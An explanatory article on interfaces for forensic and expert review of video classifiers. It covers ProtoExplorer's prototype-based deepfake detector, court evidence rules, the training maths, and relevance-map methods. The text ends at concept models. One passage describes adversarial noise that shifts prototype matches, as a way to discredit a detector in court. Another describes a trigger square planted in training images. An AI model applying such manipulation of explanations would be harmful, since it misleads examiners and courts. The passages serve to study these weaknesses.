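# Visual analytics interfaces for expert review and correction of video classifiers, and how their usefulness is tested

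## What is a visual analytics interface for a video classifier, and who needs one?

A visual analytics interface for a video classifier is software that lets a person examine how a trained model arrived at its label for a video. It provides interactive displays, such as a timeline of the model's scores or a gallery of the stored examples that the model compares with new footage. Some of these tools also let the person change the model. They are meant for people who know more about the subject of the footage than the model captures and who are responsible for the conclusion.

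A forensic examiner might need such an interface when a court wants to know whether a video is authentic. A deepfake is a video in which machine-learning software has replaced or altered a person's face, voice or movements. A deepfake detector takes in the file and returns a number, such as 0.83 for "manipulated", but the number doesn't identify anything in the video that the examiner could show a judge. According to *ProtoExplorer* (de Leeuw den Bouter, Lloret Pardo and colleagues, 2023), examiners look for a face that wobbles, blurred edges, missing facial features or skin that is too smooth, and many detectors don't explain their scores in those terms. Several open-source detectors came out of a public competition whose rules led to fully automatic programs, with no place for an expert's input. ProtoExplorer is an interface for deepfake analysis that a team from the University of Amsterdam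 and the Netherlands Forensic Institute designed with forensic examiners.

Courts also have reason to ask how a witness reached a conclusion about a video. In February 2026, New York's highest court ruled that a lower court should not have admitted three videos in a child-protection case. Writing for the majority in *Matter of M.S. (M.H.)*, Wilson (2026) noted that nobody had asked the FBI agent who testified about the files whether he had examined them for tampering or used a forensic tool. The agent had only answered "No" when asked whether he had noticed any sign of alteration. The majority found that the county had not done enough to establish that the videos were genuine, though it did not find them false. Judge Troutman, dissenting, objected that nobody had mentioned deepfakes at trial and that no evidence pointed to fabrication.

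Under a draft rule for the US federal courts, a party offering an AI system's output as evidence would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). The committee held the draft back for further study in May 2026. After expert panels in October on this draft and a separate proposal about deepfakes, the committee still appeared split, according to *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Baker Botts. The commentary gives as a possible reason that only 15 of 931 surveyed judges had reported a deepfake challenge.

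Adding more detectors does not remove the need for a witness. Maura Grossman, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, leads a Canadian project in which several detection algorithms vote on whether an item is AI-generated. She says in Global News' *Building tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence is ‘challenging’* that she tried the system twice in real situations, and both times the algorithms disagreed too much to help. Even if they had agreed, a court would need "somebody to be able to testify why they think what they think". An examiner might be able to give those reasons using other forensic methods, without a visual interface.

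### The basic terms

A *video classifier* is a trained model that assigns a label, with a score, to a video or part of one. For example, a deepfake detector labels a video "pristine" or "manipulated", and a classifier in a neuroscience laboratory may mark the moments when a mouse is grooming. Such models commonly score a recording one *clip* at a time, where a clip is a short run of consecutive frames. The detector inside ProtoExplorer uses clips of ten frames, or 0.4 seconds at 25 frames a second.

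The *score* expresses how strongly the model favours a label. Software usually turns it into a decision by comparing it with a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a clip that scores 0.83 is labelled "manipulated". Nobody can claim that 83 of every 100 clips with that score are fake unless someone has tested the model on videos of known origin and found that its scores match the actual share of fakes.

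*Optical flow* is a field computed from two video frames that gives the direction and speed of movement at each point. It can be drawn as arrows. If a mouse walks to the right in front of a fixed camera, the arrows over its body point right and the arrows over the floor have almost no length. When the mouse stops, the arrows over its body shrink too.

An *embedding* is the list of numbers a model uses to represent a clip or part of one, so that similar items lie close together. If the list held only two numbers, two clips of blurred jawlines might have the embeddings (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2), and a clip of a sharp jawline (0.1, 0.9). The straight-line distance between the two blurred clips is about 0.14, while the distance from the first blurred clip to the sharp one is about 1.13. Real embeddings are much longer. ProtoExplorer's detector lays a 16 by 16 grid over the face and describes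 each cell with 256 numbers. Nobody can draw 256 dimensions, so a tool that plots embeddings has to reduce them to two, which distorts some of the distances.

A *prototype* is a stored example from the training videos that the model compares with new input to classify it. One prototype might be a small patch from a known fake in which the edge of the chin flickers. If part of a disputed video has an embedding close to that of the patch, the score for "manipulated" goes up. A *relevance map* is an overlay that marks the pixels or moments that contributed most to a score. A bright area over a speaker's mouth means that the mouth contributed heavily to the score, but the examiner still has to determine whether anyone tampered with it.

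*Visual analytics* is analysis in which a person reasons with interactive displays of data and of a model's computations. For example, an examiner who suspects two seconds of a recording can select them on the timeline, see the scores for those frames alone, open the prototype that contributed most, and judge whether the resemblance is convincing. These displays are *linked views*, meaning that a selection in one updates the others. A printed report could contain the same charts, but the examiner could not select different frames and see the charts update.

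### Why video is harder to review than a still image

The evidence in a video may last only a few frames, and scores for the whole recording can hide it. Suppose someone has altered 15 frames of a one-minute video that runs at 25 frames a second, or 1,500 frames in all. If a detector gives those 15 frames a score of 0.9 and every other frame 0.1, the average for the video is 0.108, barely above the 0.1 an unaltered video would get. An examiner who averages only the scores from the altered half-second will see the difference, but has to find those frames first.

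Rare events also make accuracy, the usual measure of a classifier, misleading. *DeepEthogram, a machine learning pipeline for supervised behavior classification from raw pixels* (Bohnslav, Wimalasena and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a behaviour that fills 5% of the frames. A program that always answered "not present" would be right on 95% of frames but miss every occurrence. To judge a classifier, a biologist therefore needs to know how it does on the frames that contain the behaviour, as well as its overall accuracy.

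Some evidence lies in movement, which a single frame cannot show. Bohnslav and colleagues feed optical flow into their classifier because a mouse standing still and a mouse walking can look alike in a photograph. Other behaviors can be identified from one still, such as licking, where an extended tongue is enough. In *Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield*, a Californian case described in Blakes' law firm commentary *When The Evidence Is The Suspect* (2026), the court noticed that a speaker's mouth movements did not match the words. A reviewer whose interface showed only stills would have missed that cue.

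Reviewers also often have more material than they can examine closely. *VideoModerator* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) studied the review of livestreams in which vendors advertise goods on a shopping platform. A livestream generally lasts several hours, and each moderator reviews more than 10,000 clips a day, which leaves less than three seconds a clip over an eight-hour shift. Biologists who score behaviour by hand often spend at least the length of the recording on each animal. The *Mendones* court had suspicions about many other exhibits, but lacked the time, funding and technical expertise to investigate them all. Reviewers under this kind of pressure need help choosing where to look, but if a classifier fails to highlight the half-second that matters, a reviewer who opens only the highlighted passages will miss it.

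### Four groups of users and their decisions

Forensic examiners decide whether a recording is authentic. Some cases begin with a large collection, from which an automatic detector can pick out likely fakes, and others with a single disputed fragment. For a fragment, one examiner told de Leeuw den Bouter and colleagues, the task is to state which frames are suspicious and where in each one the manipulation is visible. Examiners must also be able to show a court that they considered the whole face, including the eyebrows, mouth, teeth and hairline, so they need more than a display that points only to the most suspicious region. They may also have to work from a poor file, since social media platforms compress uploads and tend to strip out the data on their origin, and the original may no longer exist by the time of a trial.

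Content moderators decide whether a video breaks a platform's rules, and which rule. The shopping platform that Tang and colleagues studied had four categories of violation: false advertising, protected products, inappropriate business and sensitive content. A moderator who finds a violation has to name the category and submit at least one screenshot, with tags or words that identify the problem, so the streamer knows what to fix. Models filter the videos first and pass the suspicious ones to moderators. When a model's result contradicts what the moderator sees, the moderator has to review the video and also work out which of the two is wrong, so a poor classifier can add to the work it was meant to reduce.

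Biologists who score animal behaviour decide, frame by frame, whether an action is present, such as licking a limb in pain research or grooming in anxiety research. Several behaviours can occur at once, so the record is a grid with a row for each frame, a column for each behaviour and a yes or no in each cell. The traditional method is to watch with a stopwatch and add up the seconds, which leaves no record of when each bout began and ended. Different researchers can also score the same behaviour quite differently. A single wrong frame hardly matters, but an error that affects treated animals more than untreated ones could be mistaken for an effect of the treatment.

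Clinicians who read ultrasound decide whether a patient has a particular condition and what to do next. A cardiologist may judge what fraction of its blood the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat by comparing the chamber at its fullest and at its emptiest. An emergency doctor may check whether the lung's surface slides against the chest wall as the patient breathes, because if it doesn't, the lung may have collapsed. If a recording is unclear and the patient is still in the room, the clinician can make another, which the examiner cannot do. The clinician's decision may also be more urgent, so an explanation that takes ten minutes to read could be useless at the bedside.

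### Judging a video, finding a model's errors and changing the model

Interfaces for these groups serve different aims, which descriptions of them often conflate. A user may want to reach a verdict on one video, or to find the model's systematic errors, which are mistakes that recur across many videos of a certain kind. A user may also want to change the model through a *correction*, which is a change to a label, a time boundary, a prototype or another part of the model.

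*A Workflow for Visual Diagnostics of Binary Classifiers using Instance-Level Explanations* (2017) adopts from earlier work the goals of understanding, diagnosing and refining a model, though its workflow leaves refinement out of scope. These goals suit a data scientist because they all concern the model, but a moderator ruling on a livestream or an examiner assessing a disputed fragment wants to know about the footage. ProtoExplorer has separate screens for analyzing a video and refining the model.

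The same observation can bear on each aim differently. Suppose an examiner finds that the prototype behind a high score shows a nose with no visible flaw. That is a reason to give the score less weight when judging this video. To establish a systematic error, the examiner would also need many videos with known labels, and would have to compare, for instance, how often the model fails on women's and men's faces. De Leeuw den Bouter and colleagues trained their detector on data that represents races and genders unevenly, a bias that no single disputed video could have revealed. Deleting the prototype can change the model's scores for every other video it assesses afterwards. In court, the deletion would also lead the other side to ask whether the unaltered model would have given the same answer.

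The people who pursue these aims may differ too. A classifier for a specialised subject needs labelled examples, but people trained in that subject, known as domain experts, are scarce. *VideoPro* (2023) describes a case in which domain experts took several weeks to label about 1,000 videos. The VideoPro system extends experts' knowledge from a small labelled set to a large unlabelled one, and its developers drew up the requirements with five machine-learning specialists. Such specialists can improve a classifier without having to judge a particular recording.

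A tool may therefore serve one aim but fail at another. The five forensic experts who tried ProtoExplorer liked being able to select a stretch of video and see the scores for that stretch alone, which helps in judging footage. But they struggled to understand the embedding plot, which the designers had added to help them pick better prototypes for the model.

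## How does a classifier decide by comparing a clip with prototypes?

ProtoExplorer's detector is a neural network called the Dynamic Prototype Network (DPNet). It compares parts of a face with short excerpts from training videos and adds up the resemblances to "pristine" and "manipulated" examples. Trinh, Tsang and colleagues developed DPNet from ProtoPNet, a classifier for photographs, in *Interpretable and Trustworthy Deepfake Detection via Dynamic Prototypes* (2021). *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet to identify bird species and car models by matching parts, such as a bird's head.

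Many explanation methods are applied after a network has made its decision. ProtoPNet and DPNet compute the decision from comparisons with prototypes, so an interface can list exactly how much each prototype contributed. A person looking at a prototype and the image compared with it may still not see the resemblance.

### From a clip to 40 similarities

ProtoExplorer's software finds the face in a frame, crops the image around it, and computes nine optical-flow fields from that frame and the nine that follow. The network receives one stack containing the crop, which shows the face, and the flow fields, which record its movement over the clip. Trinh and colleagues used ten flow fields, covering about half a second.

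The *encoder* is the part of the network that converts the stack into the 16 by 16 grid described earlier, with one embedding per cell. In the original DPNet, the crop is 256 by 256 pixels, so each cell corresponds to a 16 by 16 pixel square. A cell's embedding can also reflect the area around its square, because the encoder combines information from neighbouring pixels.

ProtoExplorer's version of DPNet has 20 prototypes for "pristine" and 20 for "manipulated", and each prototype is a list of 256 numbers, like the embedding of a cell. The network compares all 40 prototypes with all 256 cells, which makes 10,240 comparisons per clip. It converts each distance into a similarity with this formula:

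similarity = 1 / (1 + d²)

Here d is the straight-line distance between the cell's embedding and the prototype. The similarity is 1 if the two are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. The two blurred jawlines in the earlier example, with embeddings (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2), have a squared distance of 0.02 and a similarity of 0.98. The first blurred jawline and the sharp one, at (0.1, 0.9), look nothing alike, but their squared distance of 1.28 still gives a similarity of 0.44.

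For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest similarity over all the cells, which leaves 40 numbers for the whole clip. A flickering edge at one point on the jaw can produce a high similarity even if the rest of the face looks normal. But the 40 numbers don't record where the matches occurred, and a prototype taken from a chin can match best on a nose. Forensic experts later complained about mismatches of this kind. The numbers also don't show whether a flaw occurs once or in several places, a limitation that Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues note in their survey of prototype models, *This looks like what?* (2025).

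### From similarities to a probability

The last layer of the network multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results for each class. Suppose a much smaller model has only two prototypes per class and produces these numbers for a clip:

| Prototype | Similarity | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated: flickering chin | 3.0 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Manipulated: smeared teeth | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
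| Pristine: steady nose | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Pristine: natural blink | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The score for "manipulated" is 3.6 + 0.4 = 4.0, and the score for "pristine" is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.0. A function called *softmax* turns the two scores into probabilities that add up to 1. It raises the constant e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum:

P(manipulated) = e⁴ / (e⁴ + e²) = 54.6 / (54.6 + 7.4) ≈ 0.88

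The flickering-chin prototype contributes 3.6 of the 4.0 points. Without it, the "manipulated" score would be 0.4 and the probability would drop to about 17%. An examiner challenging this result should start with that prototype. The pristine prototypes matter too, because the probability depends on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 10.0 and 8.0 would also give 88%.

The similarities in the table use ProtoPNet's scale, since DPNet's cannot exceed 1. ProtoPNet computes similarity as log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where d is the distance and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The result can be well above 1 when the distance is small. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow has a similarity of 3.954 to a prototype of a clay-coloured sparrow's head and 1.447 to a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head.

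With DPNet's formula, the distances behind the four similarities in the table would give similarities of about 0.95, 0.39, 0.78 and 0.39. If the weights stayed the same, the scores would be 1.46 and 1.17, and the probability of "manipulated" would be 57% instead of 88%. In practice, training would find different weights for each formula, but the example shows why an examiner cannot compare similarities between models that use different formulas, or treat the percentage as the odds that the video is fake.

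The table leaves out each prototype's weight for the opposite class, which means that a resemblance to a pristine example can also lower the "manipulated" score. Chen and colleagues start training with a weight of 1 for a prototype's own class and −0.5 for every other class. In ProtoExplorer, de Leeuw den Bouter and colleagues add a penalty that pushes these opposite-class weights towards zero. This makes the result easier to interpret, because a manipulated prototype then counts almost entirely towards "manipulated".

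Comparing a clip with prototypes gives a result for that clip only. The preprint of *Interpretable and Trustworthy Deepfake Detection via Dynamic Prototypes* (2020), which introduces DPNet, scores a whole video by adding or averaging the class scores of clips sampled across it, which can hide a short manipulation.

### How training produces the prototypes

The prototypes begin as random numbers. Training then adjusts them and the encoder to reduce a quantity called the *loss*. In DPNet the loss has four terms.

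The *cross-entropy* term penalises wrong answers. For each training clip, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. If the clip in the table is manipulated, the term is −log(0.88), or about 0.13. If the clip is pristine, the correct label has a probability of only 0.12, and the term is about 2.13.

The *cluster* term is the smallest squared distance between any cell of a clip and any prototype of the clip's own class. Reducing it means that every training clip, whether manipulated or pristine, should contain at least one patch that resembles a prototype of its own class.

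The *separation* term uses the negative squared distance between the closest pair of a cell and a prototype from the opposite class, so reducing the term moves the pair apart. Without it, a prototype of ordinary skin could end up among the prototypes for the manipulated class, since fakes contain ordinary skin too.

The *diversity* term penalises prototypes of the same class that resemble each other. It uses the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Trinh and colleagues allow a cosine of up to 0.3 and penalise only the excess. The two blurred jawlines have a cosine of 0.99, so the penalty would be 0.69 if both were prototypes of the same class. The first blurred jawline and the sharp one have a cosine of 0.22, so there would be no penalty.

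The total loss is the cross-entropy plus a weighted sum of the other three terms. Trinh and colleagues report weights of 0.2 for cluster, −0.2 for separation and 0.1 for diversity. As written, the negative weight would cancel the minus sign already in the separation formula and pull the opposite classes together. Their software probably leaves the minus sign out of the formula and puts it in the weight.

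De Leeuw den Bouter and colleagues set the separation term's weight to 0 in ProtoExplorer's models, so the cross-entropy term is the only part of the loss that discourages a manipulated clip from resembling a pristine prototype. Training therefore shapes the prototypes differently than in the original DPNet, which also has a different number of prototypes.

None of these terms makes a prototype correspond to anything in a video, so training pauses at intervals for a *projection* step. In ProtoExplorer, this happens after every five regular training steps. The program searches the training videos of the prototype's class for the patch with the nearest embedding, then replaces the prototype with that embedding. If training had produced a prototype at (0.85, 0.18) and the two blurred jawlines were the only candidates, the program would move the prototype to (0.8, 0.2). The interface could then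 play the excerpt that this embedding came from.

Moving a prototype changes its similarity to clips, which might change some decisions. For ProtoPNet, Chen and colleagues prove a limit on how far the correct class's score can fall if the prototypes move only a short distance and certain other conditions hold. After each projection, ProtoExplorer adjusts the weights of the last layer while keeping the rest of the network fixed.

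### How well DPNet detected deepfakes

Trinh and colleagues trained DPNet on FaceForensics++, a collection of 1,000 original videos and 4,000 fakes made with four face-altering methods. They tested it on videos from the same collection and on three collections not used in training. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC) as a percentage, which is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen real video. Guessing gives 50 and perfect ranking gives 100. Xception is an image network that processes frames one at a time and has no built-in explanation.

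| Test videos | DPNet | ProtoPNet | Xception |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++, high quality | 99.20 | 97.95 | 92.30 |
| FaceForensics++, low quality | 90.91 | 77.19 | 83.93 |
| DeepfakeDetection (Google) | 92.44 | 84.46 | 91.27 |
| DeeperForensics | 90.80 | 61.59 | 87.89 |
| Celeb-DF | 68.20 | 69.33 | 63.93 |

Movement data helped most when video quality was poor. On DeeperForensics, whose videos have added noise, compression and colour changes, AUC rose from 61.59 without flow fields to 88.03 with five and 90.80 with ten. It fell to 84.85 with fifteen, and Trinh and colleagues attribute the drop to noisier input.

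Celeb-DF, a collection of celebrity deepfakes with fewer visible flaws, was much harder. When Trinh and colleagues set DPNet's threshold to make its two error rates equal, it misclassified about 37% of the real videos and 37% of the fakes, compared with 3.4% of each for high-quality FaceForensics++ videos. ProtoPNet, which uses no information about movement, did slightly better than DPNet on Celeb-DF. An examiner with a disputed video from an unknown source is working in conditions closer to the Celeb-DF test.

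The comparison with Xception is also less clear than it looks in the table. Another table in the same paper, with figures taken from earlier work, lists an AUC of 99.7 on FaceForensics++ for a version of Xception, above DPNet's 99.2, though the test conditions may have differed. DPNet was at least competitive with detectors of its time, even though it had to base its decisions on a limited set of prototypes.

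The classifier performs worse with too few prototypes. On Google's videos, AUC was 86.19 with 10 prototypes per class, 90.79 with 25, 92.44 with 50 and 91.88 with 100. ProtoExplorer's 20 per class are easier to look through than the 50 that Trinh and colleagues chose, but probably make the classifier somewhat less accurate. All these results date from 2020 or earlier and concern altered faces, so they don't show how DPNet would perform on fakes from current generators.

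### When similar embeddings don't look similar

Viewers of a prototype display may conclude that the model matched two images for the reason a person would. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested this assumption on ProtoPNet with photographs of 200 bird species. They argued that the explanation works only if patches that are similar to the model also look similar to a person, and vice versa, and they found failures in both directions.

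In their first experiment, the researchers took photographs that ProtoPNet classified correctly and added faint noise, changing each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. The photographs still looked the same to a person and kept their correct labels, but the best matches moved. In one case, a prototype of a bird's head that had matched the head in the picture matched the stomach instead. In a test on 200 photographs, the researchers could move at least one of the five strongest matches in 99.5% of cases for one version of the network and 93% for another.

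Computing such noise requires access to the model's internal calculations, so an examiner would not encounter it by chance. But someone who wanted to discredit a detector in court could use it to make a correct result look absurd.

In the second experiment, which involved no attacker, Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training photographs of 100 species as low-quality JPEG files and left those of the other 100 species unchanged. When they compressed the test photographs in the same way, three versions of ProtoPNet classified 80% to 82% correctly. With uncompressed test photographs, accuracy fell to between 45% and 50%. Only half of the species had different photographs in the two tests, so accuracy on those species must have dropped by more than 60 percentage points. The networks had learned to recognise species by traces of compression, but the displays showed only matching parts of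 birds.

Prototypes can reveal a shortcut if a person can see it. Elhadri and colleagues describe a skin-lesion classifier with a prototype that showed a coloured patch. Such patches appeared only in photographs of benign lesions, so a doctor who saw the prototype would know something was wrong. But the compression traces were almost invisible, so inspecting the bird prototypes would not have exposed them.

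This matters for deepfake detection because disputed videos have often been compressed several times. If the fakes in a training set came from social media and the real videos came straight from cameras, a detector could learn the difference in compression but display matching chins as its explanation. Trinh and colleagues avoided the simplest form of this problem by training and testing on real and fake videos at the same quality setting. Hoffmann and colleagues did not test DPNet or any other video model. They suspected that other kinds of noise, such as speckle, the grainy texture of ultrasound images, could have the same effect.

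DPNet has a further difficulty, since two patches may move alike but look quite different in a still frame. Trinh and colleagues chose moving prototypes partly because jitter and subtle discolouration are hard for people to recognise in a single image. But a viewer who sees a chin matched with a cheek cannot directly tell whether the model found the same jitter in both or made a poor match.

Trinh and colleagues also measured similarities over whole videos. In 92.5% of cases, the strongest match at any point in the video was with a prototype of the predicted class. However, similarity to the opposite class's prototypes stayed below 0.4 throughout the video in only about 65% of cases. In the rest, an examiner could find a moderate match with a manipulated prototype in a video that DPNet classified as pristine, or with a pristine prototype in one it classified as manipulated.

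### Attempts to close the gap

Hoffmann and colleagues tried remedies for both failures. Training the network on deliberately disturbed images reduced the success of the noise attack from 99.5% to 34% in one version, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 75.8% to 56.3%. Compressing training photographs at random, regardless of species, worked better. Accuracy was about 75% to 78% whether or not the test photographs were compressed, although some unexplained changes in similarity remained. The researchers called for caution but did not dispute that prototypes are generally useful.

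Later researchers changed the network itself. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) introduced scores for the consistency and stability of prototypes, and a revised ProtoPNet that improved both scores and accuracy. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) limited the area of an image that can influence each cell, so that a highlighted patch more closely matches what the network used. It reported little loss of accuracy, but noted that the consistency and stability scores are imperfect and that this type of model's measure of similarity still differs from human judgements.

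In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) recruited participants online to judge pictures of birds, cars, cats and dogs. The participants accepted only 40% of ProtoPNet's matches as similar. The best of the seven methods tested reached 43%, and several designs meant to improve on ProtoPNet did worse than it did.

The same researchers found that participants could predict ProtoPNet's decision from its explanation 96% of the time. This is compatible with the other result because participants didn't need to study the pictures. For each prototype, they saw a number standing for its class and the relative strength of the match, so they could work out the model's choice by adding up the evidence for each class. The task also included only cases in which the ten strongest prototypes were enough to reproduce the model's decision.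 ProtoPNet's explanations therefore let people follow how the model added up the evidence, even when they disagreed with the underlying comparisons, but a forensic examiner has to defend those comparisons as well.

The way an interface draws a prototype can make a poor match look convincing. ProtoPNet marks a prototype with a rectangle around the area that responded most strongly. Davoodi and colleagues found cases where this area was in the background but the rectangle also included part of the bird. They outlined the area itself instead, so participants could see which part of the image the model had responded to.

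In their survey of 53 papers published from 2019 to 2025, Elhadri and colleagues still describe the similarity gap as unresolved. Some proposed remedies show several examples of each prototype so that a viewer can look for what they share. Others separate colour from shape and texture. Of the 53 papers, 42 deal with images and only one deals with video. The survey included only papers that cite ProtoPNet and appeared in selected venues, so it may have missed models for video or ultrasound published elsewhere.

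Another problem, according to the survey, is that training the same kind of model again can produce different prototypes, because training involves chance. This makes an explanation harder to defend, since two laboratories could train DPNet on the same videos, reach the same verdict on a disputed clip, and show a court different examples to support it.

An examiner can find out what a match depends on by changing the input and measuring the similarity again. Elhadri and colleagues suggest altering a single property, such as colour, to see whether the input still matches the prototype. With DPNet, an examiner could keep the picture of the face and remove the movement from the flow fields. If the similarity to the flickering chin prototype hardly changed, flicker could not have been the main reason for the match.

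## How can a tool show which moments and regions of a video mattered?

A tool can mark the important parts of a video with a relevance map, list the concepts the model recognised, or give a written explanation. ProtoExplorer uses relevance maps because its similarity scores don't record where in the face a match occurred.

### Three ways to compute a relevance map

*Occlusion* hides part of the input and measures how much the score changes. Suppose a detector gives a clip a score of 0.83 for "manipulated". If a grey patch over the mouth lowers the score to 0.45 and the same patch over the forehead lowers it to 0.82, the map gives the mouth 0.38 and the forehead 0.01. Occlusion works with any classifier because it needs only the scores, but the model has to score the clip again for every patch. The patch can also distort the result, because real footage doesn't contain grey rectangles and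 a deepfake detector might react to their hard edges instead of the missing mouth. One version of the method in *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks* (Uchiyama, Sogi and colleagues, 2022) fills the hidden area with values typical of the surrounding pixels.

*Grad-CAM*, or gradient-weighted class activation mapping, uses the network's feature maps, which are coarse grids computed from a frame that each respond to a different pattern. It weights each feature map by its gradient, the rate at which the class score would rise if the map's values rose slightly, and then adds the weighted values at each location. Suppose one feature map has a value of 0.9 at the mouth and 0.1 at the forehead, with a weight of 2, and another has 0.2 and 0.8, with a weight of 0.5. The relevance of the mouth is 2 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.9, and that of the forehead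 is 2 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6.

Uchiyama and colleagues found that Grad-CAM took 0.021 seconds per map on one video network, while ordinary occlusion took 4.759 seconds. But a Grad-CAM map is only as detailed as the network's last grid, which can be as small as 7 by 7 cells for a whole photograph. A later section describes an echocardiography experiment that used Grad-CAM.

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) starts from the class score and passes it backwards through the network until it reaches the pixels. At each step, a unit of the network divides the relevance it has received among its inputs, in proportion to what each input contributed. Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *This looks more like that*, give the basic rule:

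relevance passed from unit j to input i = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the contribution of input i to unit j, zⱼ is the sum of these contributions over all inputs, and Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j. Suppose a unit has two inputs with values 2 and 1 and weights 3 and 2. Their contributions are 6 and 2, which add up to 8. If the unit has a relevance of 4, it passes 6/8 × 4 = 3 to the first input and 2/8 × 4 = 1 to the second, so the total is still 4. When every layer preserves the total in this way, the relevance in each layer adds up to the class score, as *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) explains.

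The basic rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If the second weight were −5.9, the contributions would be 6 and −5.9, which sum to 0.1, and the rule would pass 240 to the first input and −236 to the second. These shares still add up to 4, but a map of them would greatly exaggerate the importance of both inputs. Practical versions of LRP add a small constant to the denominator or count only the positive contributions. Under the second approach, the first input would receive all 4 points.

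The rule used to assign relevance affects what the viewer sees, even when the model and the video stay the same. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that under some rules an input with no effect on the output can still receive relevance. To check whether a highlighted area affected the score, an examiner can cover it and run the model again.

### Tracing one prototype's match back to the pixels

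LRP explains a class score, but an examiner looking at a prototype wants to know which part of the video matched it. Gautam and colleagues developed *Prototypical Relevance Propagation* (PRP) to show this. PRP traces each prototype's similarity score back to the pixels, producing a separate map for each prototype.

The program first assigns the similarity score to the grid cell that matched the prototype best and gives every other cell zero. It then divides the score among the numbers in that cell's embedding, giving more to those closest to the prototype's. If the cell's embedding is (0.9, 0.1) and the prototype is (0.8, 0.4), their squared distance is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, which gives a similarity of 0.91 under DPNet's formula. The shares are proportional to 1/0.01 and 1/0.09, so the first number receives 90% of the score, or 0.82, and the second receives 0.09. LRP rules then carry these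 shares back through the encoder to the input. Gautam and colleagues count only positive contributions in the convolutional layers, so the map shows only what supported the match.

The usual alternative to PRP is to enlarge the grid of similarities to the size of the picture. The enlarged map is blurred, and it can highlight the wrong place because it does not account for how the surrounding area influences each cell's embedding. PRP follows the connections that the network used, and can mark two separate areas that contributed to the same cell. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) adopted PRP for these reasons, citing an earlier comparison of visualisation methods.

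Gautam and colleagues illustrate the difference with a photo collection in which 15% to 20% of the horse pictures carry a photographer's watermark. For one prototype of the class "horse", the enlarged map highlighted the lower left corner of a picture, which contained both grass and the watermark. The PRP map put high relevance on the watermark's letters, so a viewer could see that the network was using the watermark to recognise horses.

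The researchers also pasted a yellow square onto every stop sign in a set of training images. The resulting network recognised 100% of test stop signs with the square but only 6.5% of those without it. The enlarged maps suggested that two of the ten stop-sign prototypes had picked up part of the square. Removing those two reduced accuracy on signs with the square to 21.6%, but retraining the last layer raised it back to 88.8%, so the remaining prototypes must also have contained information about the square. In another network, trained with the square on half of the stop signs, the PRP maps showed all ten prototypes responding to it, three of them more weakly than the rest.

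The final version of ProtoExplorer uses PRP instead of enlarged similarity maps. De Leeuw den Bouter and colleagues also use the PRP map to choose which area of the training video to crop and display as the prototype. The prototype's picture therefore depends on the mapping method too, and a different set of LRP rules might produce a different crop.

PRP produces a map whether the match is good or poor. In the earlier example, the sharp jawline had a similarity of only 0.44 to the blurred one, and PRP would still show exactly which pixels produced that score. The examiner has to look at the prototype to judge whether the resemblance is meaningful.

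### What goes wrong over time

Methods made for photographs can lose the timing of an event in video. Uchiyama and colleagues ran Grad-CAM on two networks that classify actions from clips of 16 frames, each 112 by 112 pixels. The resulting maps were 1×4×4, with one step in time and a grid of four by four cells. Each cell covered a square of 28 by 28 pixels in all 16 frames. If someone had altered only the fifth and sixth frames, the map would have looked the same over those frames as over the untouched ones. Stretching the map to the size of the clip doesn't recover the lost timing.

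The simplest form of occlusion for video covers the same rectangle in a series of frames, so a moving diver soon leaves the covered area. The rectangle then hides the diver in some frames and the swimming pool in others, and the change in the classifier's score has no clear meaning.

Uchiyama and colleagues' adaptive occlusion method moves each patch with the object beneath it. For the smaller of their datasets, the program places 196 points on the first frame, eight pixels apart, and uses optical flow to follow them through the clip. It covers a 16-by-16-pixel square around each point in every frame. Because different parts of a person often move together, it hides each patch at the same time as the three whose movements are most similar. Producing a map took 0.728 seconds, much less than ordinary occlusion, and a faster approximation took 0.302 seconds.

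In the researchers' examples, the adaptive maps follow a diving or jumping person smoothly, while Grad-CAM and ordinary occlusion fail to follow the changes over time. But each patch covers its object throughout the clip, unless the object leaves the picture. A large drop in the score therefore shows that the diver mattered, but not whether the take-off or the entry into the water was responsible. Hiding the object for only a few frames at a time would distinguish those moments, but would require many more runs.

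A deepfake examiner needs to know both where and when something suspicious happened. DPNet's clips are so short that a sequence of scores can show roughly when it happened, and a PRP map can show where in the face the match was. Within a clip, though, an overlay that adds the relevance of the face crop to that of the flow fields wouldn't show whether the picture or the movement was responsible.

### Explanations built from concepts

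With a relevance map, the viewer has to work out what the marked area contains. A *concept bottleneck model* instead describes the video with a list of recognisable concepts, such as "bow" or "shoot", and bases its decision on that list. As with prototypes, an interface can show how much each concept contributed.

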